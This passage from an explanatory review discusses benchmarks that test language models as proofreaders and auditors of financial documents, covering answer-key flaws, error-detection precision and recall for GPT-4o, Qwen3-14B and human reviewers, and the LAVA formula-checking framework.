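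An incomplete answer key can also lower a good checker's score. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines tests in which models audit the recorded actions of other AI systems. One planted change also broke a second rule, but the original key listed only the first violation, so a model lost points for correctly reporting the second. A test with bank statements could easily have the same flaw. Misreading a balance in the middle of a statement breaks the equations in two rows, and with a key that listed only one of those rows, reporting the other would count as a false alarm.

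In the same study, the researchers found that all 200 of their prompts told the model there was exactly one fault, so it never had to decide whether a record was clean. They therefore built matched tasks with no faults, one fault or two, and measured false positives along with the share of faults found.

### Reviewing whole documents

He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, tested a broader kind of proofreading. Their benchmark contains 973 mostly Chinese documents, including research reports, tender announcements and insurance contracts, with 4,123 planted errors of 15 kinds. A model had to quote each faulty sentence and name the type of error, and was not told how many errors a document contained.

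GPT-4o had the best F1 score, 48.3%. It found 67.1% of the errors, but only 37.8% of the passages it flagged were correct findings. In one case it flagged "2025" as an impossible date in a sentence about a company's first-quarter report for that year. GPT-4o had also written the planted errors and helped select them, which may have given it an advantage.

Two finance students who reviewed 100 of the documents made the opposite kind of mistake. In each broad category of error, at least 83% of their findings were right, but they found only 44% to 61% of the errors. Their overall F1 score was 63.6%. A person reviewing a model's findings could therefore remove many false alarms, but would probably also miss errors the model had missed.

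Reasoning before answering helped mainly by reducing false alarms. With reasoning, Qwen3-14B's precision doubled from 25.3% to 50.8%, while its recall rose only from 29.4% to 37.5%. He et al. ran the GPT models on the main benchmark in May 2025, so those models' scores are out of date. On a small English set of 56 documents, the newer GPT-5 scored 53.4%.

The benchmark leaves out balance sheets and income statements because checking them often requires the records behind the figures. It includes calculation errors, which were among the hardest to find. GPT-4o's F1 score on them was only about 9%, and Qwen3-14B's was 19%. One example gives the annual demand for hip joint systems as 285,995 units, made up of 102,264, 173,303 and 1,042. These parts add up to 9,386 less than the total because the last figure should be 10,428.

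An ordinary program could do that addition perfectly, but only if it were given the figures that belong together. *LAVA* (2026), a framework for auditing financial documents, uses a language model to select them. The model writes a formula, a program calculates the result, and a second model checks that the formula matches the rule. This prevents errors in addition, but a formula that left out Cisco's other current assets would still produce a false alarm unless the second model detected the omission.
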